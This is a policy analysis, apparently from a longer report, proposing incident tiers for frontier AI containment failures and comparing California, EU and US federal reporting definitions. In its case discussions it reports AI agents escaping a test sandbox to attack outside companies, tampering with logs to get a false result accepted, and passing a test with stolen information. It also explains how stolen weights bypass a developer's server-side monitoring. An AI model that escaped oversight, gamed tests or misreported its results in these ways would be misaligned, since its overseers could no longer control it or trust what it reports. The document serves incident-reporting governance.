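Anthropic's staged release of Mythos shows how this would work. In April 2026 it gave only a select group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026) explains that the group included organisations behind critical software, so that they could repair flaws before hackers found them. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version built on the same base model, according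 to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Neither release would count as a loss of containment. However, a contractor's employee reportedly got into the restricted model and let colleagues use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. This would count as a loss of containment because the plan did not include those people.

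This approach is weak because AI developers would write their own permits, and a vague plan is hard to breach. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, instead proposes that the developer write a "national security case" before a public release. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose national security risks, and any event that weakens a claim in it would be an incident. For example, if the developer claims that the model cannot help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, one convincing counterexample would be an incident, even if it harms nobody.

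Ortega's test is based on the reasons the developer gave for thinking the model was safe, which makes it harder to evade than a list of permissions. But it is too broad for Tier 1, because it would count a careful experiment in which an outside researcher weakened one of the developer's claims and nothing escaped. It would work better in the lower tiers, for recording signs that a barrier is weaker than the developer thought.

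Excluding planned releases does not imply that they are safe. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model could do more harm than a theft, because more people would have them. But that decision should be judged before the release, so an accident statistic is the wrong tool for it.

### Who the responsible party is

API's guide lists three questions to help companies settle in advance which of them counts an event: who is responsible for the facility's performance, who runs the prevention programme, and who investigates and corrects the causes afterwards. For AI, these can be different companies.

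Suppose an online shop builds an ordering agent on a developer's model and gives it a password that lets it delete a supplier's records. The agent misreads an instruction and deletes them. The shop is mainly responsible for the event because it could have withheld the password. If a user instead got the agent to explain how to make nerve gas, the developer's safeguards would have failed, and the developer would be responsible.

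One workable rule is to assign each barrier in advance to the company that controls it. The developer would be responsible for the weights, access to the model and the model's own safeguards, while the customer would be responsible for the tools, passwords and network connections it adds. If barriers on both sides failed, both companies would record the event under a shared reference so that industry totals counted it once. This departs from API's single responsible party, and companies could still dispute which barrier failed. For an open-weight model, most of the responsibility would pass to whoever runs it, because the developer cannot monitor that copy or switch it off.

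Testing by outside evaluators needs a stricter rule. The closest industrial case is a tolling operation, in which a company with specialised equipment processes material for another. API only advises the hiring company to encourage the toller to consider applying the standard. If AI developers followed the same rule, they could keep their riskiest tests off their own records by hiring someone else to host them. Anthropic, by contrast, said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, although Irregular had supplied the environment. A definition could require any developer that provides a model with its usual safeguards switched off to do the same.

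A victim's poor security should not shift responsibility either. A refinery still has to count a gas leak if its neighbours left their windows open. One of OpenAI's agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it to launch attacks on Hugging Face. The application did not require a login, and Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The release would still be OpenAI's event because it began in OpenAI's sandbox.

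### Where the chemical comparison fails

When gas leaks, less of it remains in the tank, so a site can sometimes discover the leak by checking its stock. When someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place, so the developer has no loss to notice. The definition can therefore count a copy held by an unauthorized person as a release, even if the developer still has the original. It would also need a default for uncertain cases. CCPS tells companies to assume one hour when they do not know how long a leak lasted. Similarly, AI developers could be required to assume that an intruder took a copy if the intruder had the means to do so and the developer cannot rule it out from the logs.

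A leak of weights also cannot be cleaned up. A wall can hold spilled oil, but a single copy of the weights can become a thousand. Even inside the company, OpenAI had trouble finding every version of the models it wanted to shut down. It reported the whole family shut down by 23 July, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a hostile AI system might leave dormant copies on many devices, so containing it would not necessarily remove it. For stolen weights, the definition therefore has to drop the ideas of secondary containment and of a release that ends. Both ideas still make sense for access and actions, because a developer can close an account or disconnect an agent.

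In a social media post that Johnson quotes, Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that frontier companies' models need machines that "are functionally supercomputers" and exist essentially only in data centres. He said a model therefore could not copy itself out and run in the wild. The hardware requirement would also stop most amateur thieves from using stolen weights, but not a government or a company with a data centre of its own. Scarce hardware limits the harm, but it should not count as containment because the developer did not build it as a barrier and does not control it.

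A developer is also in the business of letting people use its model, so the safeguards have to let millions of answers through and stop a few, whereas a tank is meant to keep everything in. This problem is manageable because the permit rule already covers equipment that is supposed to emit something. Only a departure from the documented limits counts as a loss of containment.

Chemicals do not look for weak points, but thieves and some agents do. API's definition does not depend on motive, so it can cover theft without any change. The harder problem is that barriers which look strong against accidents can be weak against repeated attempts. Suppose each of 1,200 agents makes one independent attempt on a barrier, with one chance in a thousand of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is

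1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%,

and if the agents share what they learn, the others can follow. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that attackers have to defeat all of them at once. Agents may also interfere with the evidence, as the attempts to tamper with logs showed. An AI definition can keep the industrial wording on this point, but it should require records that the model cannot reach.

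The comparison is weakest for outputs. Chlorine is toxic to anyone who breathes it, but the same answer from a model can help one person and be dangerous when given to another. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained the attackers' real commands. The company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model on its own machines, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts. The filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker who submitted the same material. Reducing leaks from a tank has no comparable drawback, but a stricter filter may also block the people repairing the damage.

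The content of a model's output is therefore not enough to make its release dangerous. An answer that gets past a filter could be a Tier 1 event only if there is also evidence about who received it or what it enabled them to do. The developer often lacks that evidence, since it may know little more about a user than an email address and a payment card.

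## Whether harm must occur first: what current laws count

A law that counts an event only after harm occurs depends on evidence linking the harm to the event, which can be scarce for stolen weights as well as for model outputs. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them in October to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. A breach trigger would make the theft reportable in March. A consequence trigger would make it reportable in October at the earliest, and only if somebody connected the death to the stolen model. RP 754 uses both kinds of trigger, but current laws for frontier developers rely mainly on consequence triggers.

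### California's definition

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, lists four kinds of incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, gives an earlier version of the list.

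| Kind of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a model's weights without authorisation | The same, but only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophe | Harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised | The same, with a different definition of catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model, which causes death, injury or damage to money or property | The same, but only for death or bodily injury |
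| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | The same, but only if the way it does so shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in a company's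 share price as property damage.

These figures matter most when a model helps a person do harm. Suppose a model explains to a user how to make a nerve agent, and the user kills 40 people with it. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user wanted, and it deceived no one at the developer. The incident could therefore count only under the catastrophe category, and on the natural reading 40 deaths are too few. By contrast, an incident in which a model escaped its developer's control would count even if the only harm it caused was a broken arm.

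The list also does not include putting a model into use without the approval or tests its developer's rules require. SB 53 treats this as a violation instead of an incident. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for failing to report.

The law defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Its whistleblower chapter, which protects employees who handle the risk of such incidents, includes a theft of weights that results only in property damage, but its reporting chapter does not. An employee could therefore have legal protection because they work on a kind of theft that their employer has no duty to report.

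New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. California allows 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. A Tier 1 count needs a common definition, and this is the closest US law has come to one.

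It may yield few incidents to count, however. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the definition. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could be nearly empty, even though agents from several developers broke into outside systems in the preceding year. An indicator that stays at zero through such a year can't be used to rank companies or identify a trend.

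### How the bill came to require harm

Under the July version of the bill, any theft of weights counted, whatever the thief did next. By September the bill no longer had this trigger. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" since the committee passed it. One change it listed was that some categories of incident now covered only those that "actually result in harm".

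The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Scott Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, and Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign".

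Less conspicuous edits also narrowed the definition. The July text included assisting in a cyberattack among the dangerous acts behind a catastrophic risk. The enacted law covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it probably excludes a billion-dollar attack in which a gang directs the model step by step. The July text also counted damage from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have let the state add up related events. The final text counts only damage from "a single incident". Another edit broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

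Correcting SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident will take new legislation. Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer and recommend updates, but this requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. API's committee, by contrast, has revised its Tier 1 thresholds with each new edition.

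### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health;
- critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption;
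- someone's obligations under EU law to protect fundamental rights are infringed;
- property or the environment suffers serious harm.

This bar is much lower than California's. One person's serious illness is enough, and so is serious property damage, even if it is below a billion dollars. But these triggers still require harm to have occurred. Fundamental rights are a partial exception, since a company can infringe an obligation to protect them without injuring anyone.

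The breach trigger comes from a supplementary document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. The code's deadline for the initial report depends on what happened.

| What happened | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
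| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of weights, by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Under the code, a developer must report a theft of weights to the AI Office within five days, even if the thief has done nothing with them. The deadline is shorter than the one for reporting a death, which makes sense because a warning about stolen weights may still prevent harm.

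act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that under the code, a developer that lacks some of the required information reports what it has and records that the rest is missing. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. A full report also covers any safeguards that failed and any related pattern in the developer's monitoring data, such as a run of near misses. California's reporting form has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

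The code's legal status is weak because signing it is voluntary. Separate Commission guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that those guidelines are not binding. A developer that disputed whether a breach counts could rely on the four results in the Act, none of which is a security breach as such.

The Act's second weakness is its treatment of models that are not yet on the market. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and lawmakers were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used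 for research or prototyping before their release. If that reading is right, a developer could argue that the reporting duty never applied to an unreleased model, however much damage it did.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

The break-in is a good test of these definitions because the breach was severe but the harm was modest. Nobody was killed or injured, so it doesn't fall under California's weights category or its loss-of-control category, whether or not OpenAI had lost control in the legal sense. The catastrophe category covers this kind of conduct, since OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

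Only deception remains, and all of its elements must be present. Arnold and Llerena went through them in July, when little about the incident was public.

They thought the evidence could support either answer on whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen information, but they may just have used every available means of solving the task. Agents were later found to have tried to tamper with logs to get a false result accepted, which makes deception easier to argue. A sceptic could still reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that this differs from subverting the company's controls.

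The law also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

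The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible consequences of a model's actions, but that so do most other capability improvements. They add that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could answer that the agents did two of the three things on the law's list of catastrophic conduct. Reasonable officials could decide this either way, and California's officials decided that the incident fell below the threshold.

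The break-in might well have been reportable under the July 2025 wording, before two amendments narrowed the definitions. Loss of control then included damage to money or property, which could have covered Hugging Face's repair costs, and the deception category did not mention catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that it is often impossible to know whether a model deceived its developer, and what that implies about future risk, until someone has investigated. The report is supposed to start that investigation, so filing it can't sensibly depend on the answers.

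In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta consider it arguable that the break-in was not a serious incident, because it led to none of the four results listed in the Act. Herbosch and Bastians conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026) that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The case for reporting is strong under the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks, but weaker under the Act alone. The testing exemption could also make later cases harder. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and a developer whose escaped agents all ran on unreleased models would have more room to claim the exemption.

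The AI Office has sought information beyond what companies provide voluntarily. It gained enforcement powers in August and later sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, having found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The requests ask about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports on a later OpenAI incident known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had been in contact with the AI Office about it but had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv added that it is not entirely clear under the law how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. After only a few months of enforcement,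 OpenAI had notified the office of one incident and filed no formal report on another, and it was not obvious which decision reflected the correct reading of the law.

### What a harm requirement misses

Gomez and colleagues tested the difference between the two designs by building their own escalation rule and running incidents through it. The rule has eight criteria, which a reviewer applies in order:

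1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the incident fall within the scheme's scope, or does an existing law exclude it, as with some military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a mass-casualty weapon, did weights leave the developer, or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, whether or not harm has followed.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that the reviewer should assess them together?
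5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing the incident need more than one country?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If harm was narrowly avoided, did the near miss expose a weakness that exists elsewhere?

The team applied the list to ten incidents and classed five as needing an international response: a state-backed hacking campaign that used Claude, the mass spread of sexualised deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a group of Russian influence campaigns, and an effort to plant propaganda in chatbot training data. Two others produced a lower-level alert, including a database whose exposure had done little damage but could have done a great deal. The team excluded the remaining three under the rule, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

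From this exercise and a reading of the laws, Gomez and colleagues conclude that triggers requiring confirmed harm miss cases such as stolen weights and help with weapons. The developer can see the theft or the dangerous answer, but any harm happens outside its systems, perhaps much later. Whoever sees the harm, such as a hospital or the police, may not know that a model played a part. They argue for escalation before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. Health authorities already do this with smallpox, where a single case requires notification.

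The ten incidents give the conclusion only limited support. None was a theft of model weights, and the only weapons case was the ricin plot, which the rule excluded. The researchers also designed the rule they were testing, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgement calls. The conclusion rests instead on the argument about who can see what, which is sound and which anyone can check against the text of SB 53. That text is worse on this point than the paper implies, because the paper quotes the whistleblower definition, in which property damage is enough, while the reporting duty requires a death or an injury.

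The stress test also found harms that cannot be tied to a single event. At its peak, xAI's Grok chatbot was producing roughly 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The researchers thought that one image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would score four or five. Under SB 53's "single incident" wording, a reviewer cannot add them up. Slower harms are even harder to report because they have no start date. OpenAI has estimated, for example, that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. For these cases, Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring the rate and escalating when it changes abnormally. This separate treatment is probably right, because a Tier 1 scheme counts sudden events. API likewise left cancer risks out of its thresholds, without implying that carcinogens were harmless.

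A harm requirement also fits badly with the purpose of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that policymakers need not choose between acting blindly and waiting too long. But a disaster that kills more than 50 people would reach the news even without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that a law covering only mass damage or deaths gives the government little new information. At a minimum, they would make the theft of a model and the loss of control over one reportable even when no harm has occurred.

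### The case for requiring harm

One reason people wanted narrower triggers was legal certainty. A company that can be fined for failing to report should be able to tell when it must report. It is usually easy to establish whether someone died, but "loss of control" and "deception" have no settled meaning for software. The EU's experience supports this concern. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the Act's definition. The Commission has since drafted guidance for AI systems in high-risk uses. On environmental harm, according to Freshfields, the Commission asks companies to consider the environment's prior condition and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The guidance helps, but it still leaves a lot to judgement.

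But the vague terms in that list describe harm. "Serious harm to property" is no clearer than "deception", and any trigger based on consequences also requires proof that the model caused the harm. Some breaches are much easier to verify. If a server log records the transfer of a complete copy of the weights to an outside address, two reviewers will agree on what happened. Legal certainty is therefore an argument for concrete triggers, whether they describe a breach or a consequence.

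The risk of over-reporting is a stronger objection. Frontier developers run enormous numbers of agents, which break small rules all the time. If every such act were reportable, a small state office could receive thousands of reports and overlook the one that mattered. Gomez and colleagues face a version of this problem, since a trigger that is always active makes escalation meaningless. The objection applies strongly to a broad category such as "a model circumvented a control", but hardly at all to theft of frontier weights, which should be rare enough for an agency to review every case.

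Reporting also takes time, and the deadline falls when the same engineers are trying to stop the incident. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest a short notice first, with a full account once the company has dealt with the incident. They think many incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, could have relaxed deadlines. They also usefully propose that the definition can be broad when the duty is light but should narrow as the duty gets heavier. California's narrow definition is hard to justify by the effort of reporting, because the report is only a few lines long. A Tier 1 classification that led to an independent investigation would impose a much heavier duty, so a narrow definition would suit it better.

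The concern that reporting duties discourage testing is harder to dismiss. If developers must report only what their own risk assessments find, the easiest way to comply is to assess less. A definition based on deaths avoids this problem, because a death counts however little the company tests. Arnold and Llerena would counter the incentive by setting a minimum standard for assessments and by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. The minimum standard is essential if breaches are to count.

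Broad reporting also exposes companies to legal risk. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies may respond by having lawyers write reports that reveal very little. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but the state can still pass them to the legislature or federal agencies. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends piloting "safe harbors" that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and frankly. The brief also recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, so it treats legal protection as something companies would get in return for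 a broader definition of what they must report.

These objections are good reasons to keep the top tier narrow and its wording concrete, but they do not show that the definition must include an injury. RP 754 keeps its top tier narrow with a quantity threshold instead.

### The US federal definition

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, but in October 2026 the federal government began to build a reporting process. Its first published definition does not require harm.

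After Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The day after that decision, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

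The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break limits its operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. Such an incident "may or may not affect an external party". A near miss stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where it can be the target, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even without hacking anything.

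The Hugging Face break-in clearly meets this definition because the agents left their sandbox and attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A reviewer does not have to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how close the incident came to causing a catastrophe. Of the definitions in US law and guidance, this one is closest to the industrial definition of a loss of containment.

The definition of a control incident covers only part of what a developer has to contain, because it is limited to "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. It excludes stealing the weights and tricking a model into explaining how to culture a virus. The agencies say it also excludes an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. This limit makes sense in guidance about agents that act on their own, but a Tier 1 standard that used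 the definition unchanged would miss stolen weights and most cases in which a model gives a user hazardous help.

The definition also has no upper tier. It depends on the word "significant", but the agencies don't say how to measure significance. They advise developers to create their own severity scores and list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work. Until such scores exist, an agent that changes its own permissions for a minute and one that spends three days inside another company's servers can both count as control incidents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced plans to update the agency's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources for model developers.

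The federal work could change what counts in California without a new state law. SB 53 lets the emergency services office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, but violates state law if it does so and falls short, so even a voluntary federal document could become enforceable. However, a developer that can report almost nothing under California's definition has little reason to choose a federal standard that would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

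## Leaked weights and unauthorised deployment

Of the two main American definitions, the federal definition of a control incident leaves out theft, and California's counts stolen weights only after a death or an injury. Yet the theft of a dangerous model is the clearest case for a breach trigger. No standards body has graded such thefts or other unauthorised possession or use of a model, so the tiers suggested below are illustrations.

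### Why a full copy should count at once

Developers largely agree that they have to protect their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies. Eleven included measures to secure the weights, while nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

A stolen copy of a model's full weights lacks most of the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, describes four layers of protection against hackers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse destructive requests, monitors conversations, records strikes against each account, and requires heavy users of risky functions to prove who they are. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. The other three run on OpenAI's computers, so they don't work on a copy run elsewhere. Whoever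 holds the weights can also train the model further until it complies, at a small fraction of the cost of building it.

OpenAI also relies heavily on monitoring its users. It accepts that someone may discover a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards on almost any request. It considers the remaining risk acceptable partly because it could still catch the person through monitoring and fix the weakness. OpenAI could not fix a stolen copy or monitor its use, so it would not see any harm that followed.

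A leak of weights is also permanent. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then many people had the files on their own machines. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on a memory stick. Frontier models are bigger, but copies of them would be no easier to recover.

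A leak of a full copy of a dangerous model should be Tier 1 from the day the developer knows, or has to assume, that it happened. A thief may never use the file, or may delete it, and an extortionist might offer to delete it for a payment, but nobody can verify that no other copy exists.

### Which thefts belong in the top tier

The LLaMA leak would be a poor candidate for Tier 1. The models were weak by today's standards, and in July 2023 Meta released their successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. If every loss of weights were Tier 1, that leak would be in the same tier as the theft of a model that can break into well-defended networks. RP 754 avoids this problem with hazard classes, and a rule for weights needs them too. The theft of a weak model could be Tier 2, and copying weights that are already public would not count as a release.

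Suppose a thief takes a model's weights a week before the developer plans to publish them. The developer could argue that the thief got them only a week early, but its final tests might have led it to cancel the publication. The theft could start as Tier 2 and move to Tier 1 if those tests found a dangerous capability.

The hazard class should reflect what a model can do once somebody has removed its refusals. OpenAI already does roughly this when it checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It scores refusals as successes, so that a cautious model does not look incapable. It also placed GPT-5.3-Codex in a higher risk category for hacking because it could not rule out that the model belonged there. Defaulting to the higher category suits stolen models well, because a developer could not use unfinished testing to claim a lower tier.

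Partial copies are hard to grade because the share of the file that escaped is a poor measure of severity. A chlorine leak can be graded by the amount released, but half of a model's weights may be worthless or nearly enough to rebuild the model. Engineers sometimes shrink models by deleting layers and retraining what remains, so a thief with most of the file and enough computing power might recover much of the model's ability. A partial copy should count as a full one unless the developer can show that the missing part would stop a capable thief.

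API's one-hour window would also be a mistake here. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, and an intruder sends them out at one megabyte a second to avoid attention. The whole model leaves in about eleven and a half days, but only 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.36% of the file, leave in any one hour. Stolen pieces accumulate instead of dispersing like gas from a slow leak, so a rule for weights has to add up everything that reached the same party, however long it took.

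**Encrypted copies** of the weights are useless without the key. If the developer kept the key elsewhere and nobody reached it, one barrier still holds, which is a reason not to classify the theft as Tier 1. But the thief can keep the file for years and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail. Tier 2 seems right, with a duty to reclassify the event if the key gets out. An intruder on a computer running the model may not need the key, however, because the computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run it.

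**Access without proof of copying** is harder to judge, because the developer has to decide what an intruder might have done. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up.

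In refinery terms, the intrusion was closer to a fire in the office building than to a leak from the process. It would count as a containment event if the business systems held a password or connection that led to the weights. The developer would then have to assume the weights had been copied unless it could rule that out from its logs. Neither company has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders cannot check whether the systems held such access. An unnamed Trump administration official took the intrusion more seriously, arguing that if a new startup could do it, the Chinese might not be far behind. That is a good reason to record the event in Tier 3 and examine how the intrusion happened, but it is not evidence that any weights got out.

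The startup Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers, although Anthropic complains that Cathedral did not disclose all its testing. A Tier 1 count should leave out authorised tests that stay within their terms, or companies would have a reason to stop inviting them. A tester who copied weights to an outside computer without permission would still cause a release.

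**Insider theft** differs because the person may have had permission to use the weights. The release happens when a copy goes to a place or person that the permission did not cover. An engineer who takes weights home on a laptop to finish some work has still caused a release, because API's definition does not depend on motive.

A case at OpenAI, also in October, shows the limits of an insider rule. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television on 30 September. Federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied out weights, source code or customer data.

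On those facts there was no loss of containment. Recorded secrets might help a rival train a better model, but a definition that covered trade secrets would also cover many cases of employees changing jobs. But "no indications" can mean either that complete logs show no loss of containment or that nobody kept the logs that would show one. A Tier 1 rule could require the developer to state which logs it checked and which periods they covered, and to have an outside reviewer confirm the answer.

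**Imitation** lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival collects large numbers of the model's answers and trains another model on them, a method called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did in the researchers' own small comparison.

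Distillation, like theft, can leave an outsider with a capable model that the developer can't monitor. But the developer's model was permitted to release each answer the outsider collected, and it is hard to measure how much ability was transferred. The nearest industrial equivalent is an emission beyond permit limits, because each answer is acceptable but the total is not. Distillation could count as Tier 2 when someone uses fake accounts to collect answers on a large scale. It would be Tier 1 only if tests showed that the imitation had gained a highly dangerous ability from those answers. Testers can check this if the imitator publishes its model, but otherwise they will rarely be able to.

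### Outsiders who get into a restricted model

Unauthorised access to a restricted model is less serious than theft of its weights, because the developer can close the account. The clearest reported case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which a contractor's employee reportedly accessed and let colleagues use. Mythos had a list of approved organisations, so these users were easy to identify as outsiders.

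The developer also has a record of what the outsiders asked, which it would not have for a stolen copy. Unauthorised access to a dangerous model could therefore start as Tier 2. It would move to Tier 1 if the logs showed that the outsiders had used the restricted abilities for an attack, or if the logs were missing. People who get onto an approved list by lying about who they are should also count as outsiders, because the developer authorised the person they pretended to be. OpenAI accepts that its vetting will not keep out every bad actor.

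The line is less clear when a developer restricts functions instead of people. Fortune (2026) reported that paid ChatGPT users could use GPT-5.3-Codex as soon as it was released. OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, and set up a trusted-access programme for vetted security professionals. But according to the system card, logged-in users get the advanced hacking abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and only those who frequently use the riskier functions have to verify their identity. An unverified user therefore becomes unauthorised by exceeding a usage limit that OpenAI sets and can change.

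This gives developers an awkward incentive to authorise more people, since doing so leaves fewer who can count as unauthorised. A cautious staged release may lead to a Tier 1 event that would be impossible if the developer had released the same model to everyone. A shared minimum standard for who may use models of a given hazard class would help, but the industry does not have one.

### Release before the safeguards are ready

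A developer can release a model to exactly the people it intended and still break its own rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

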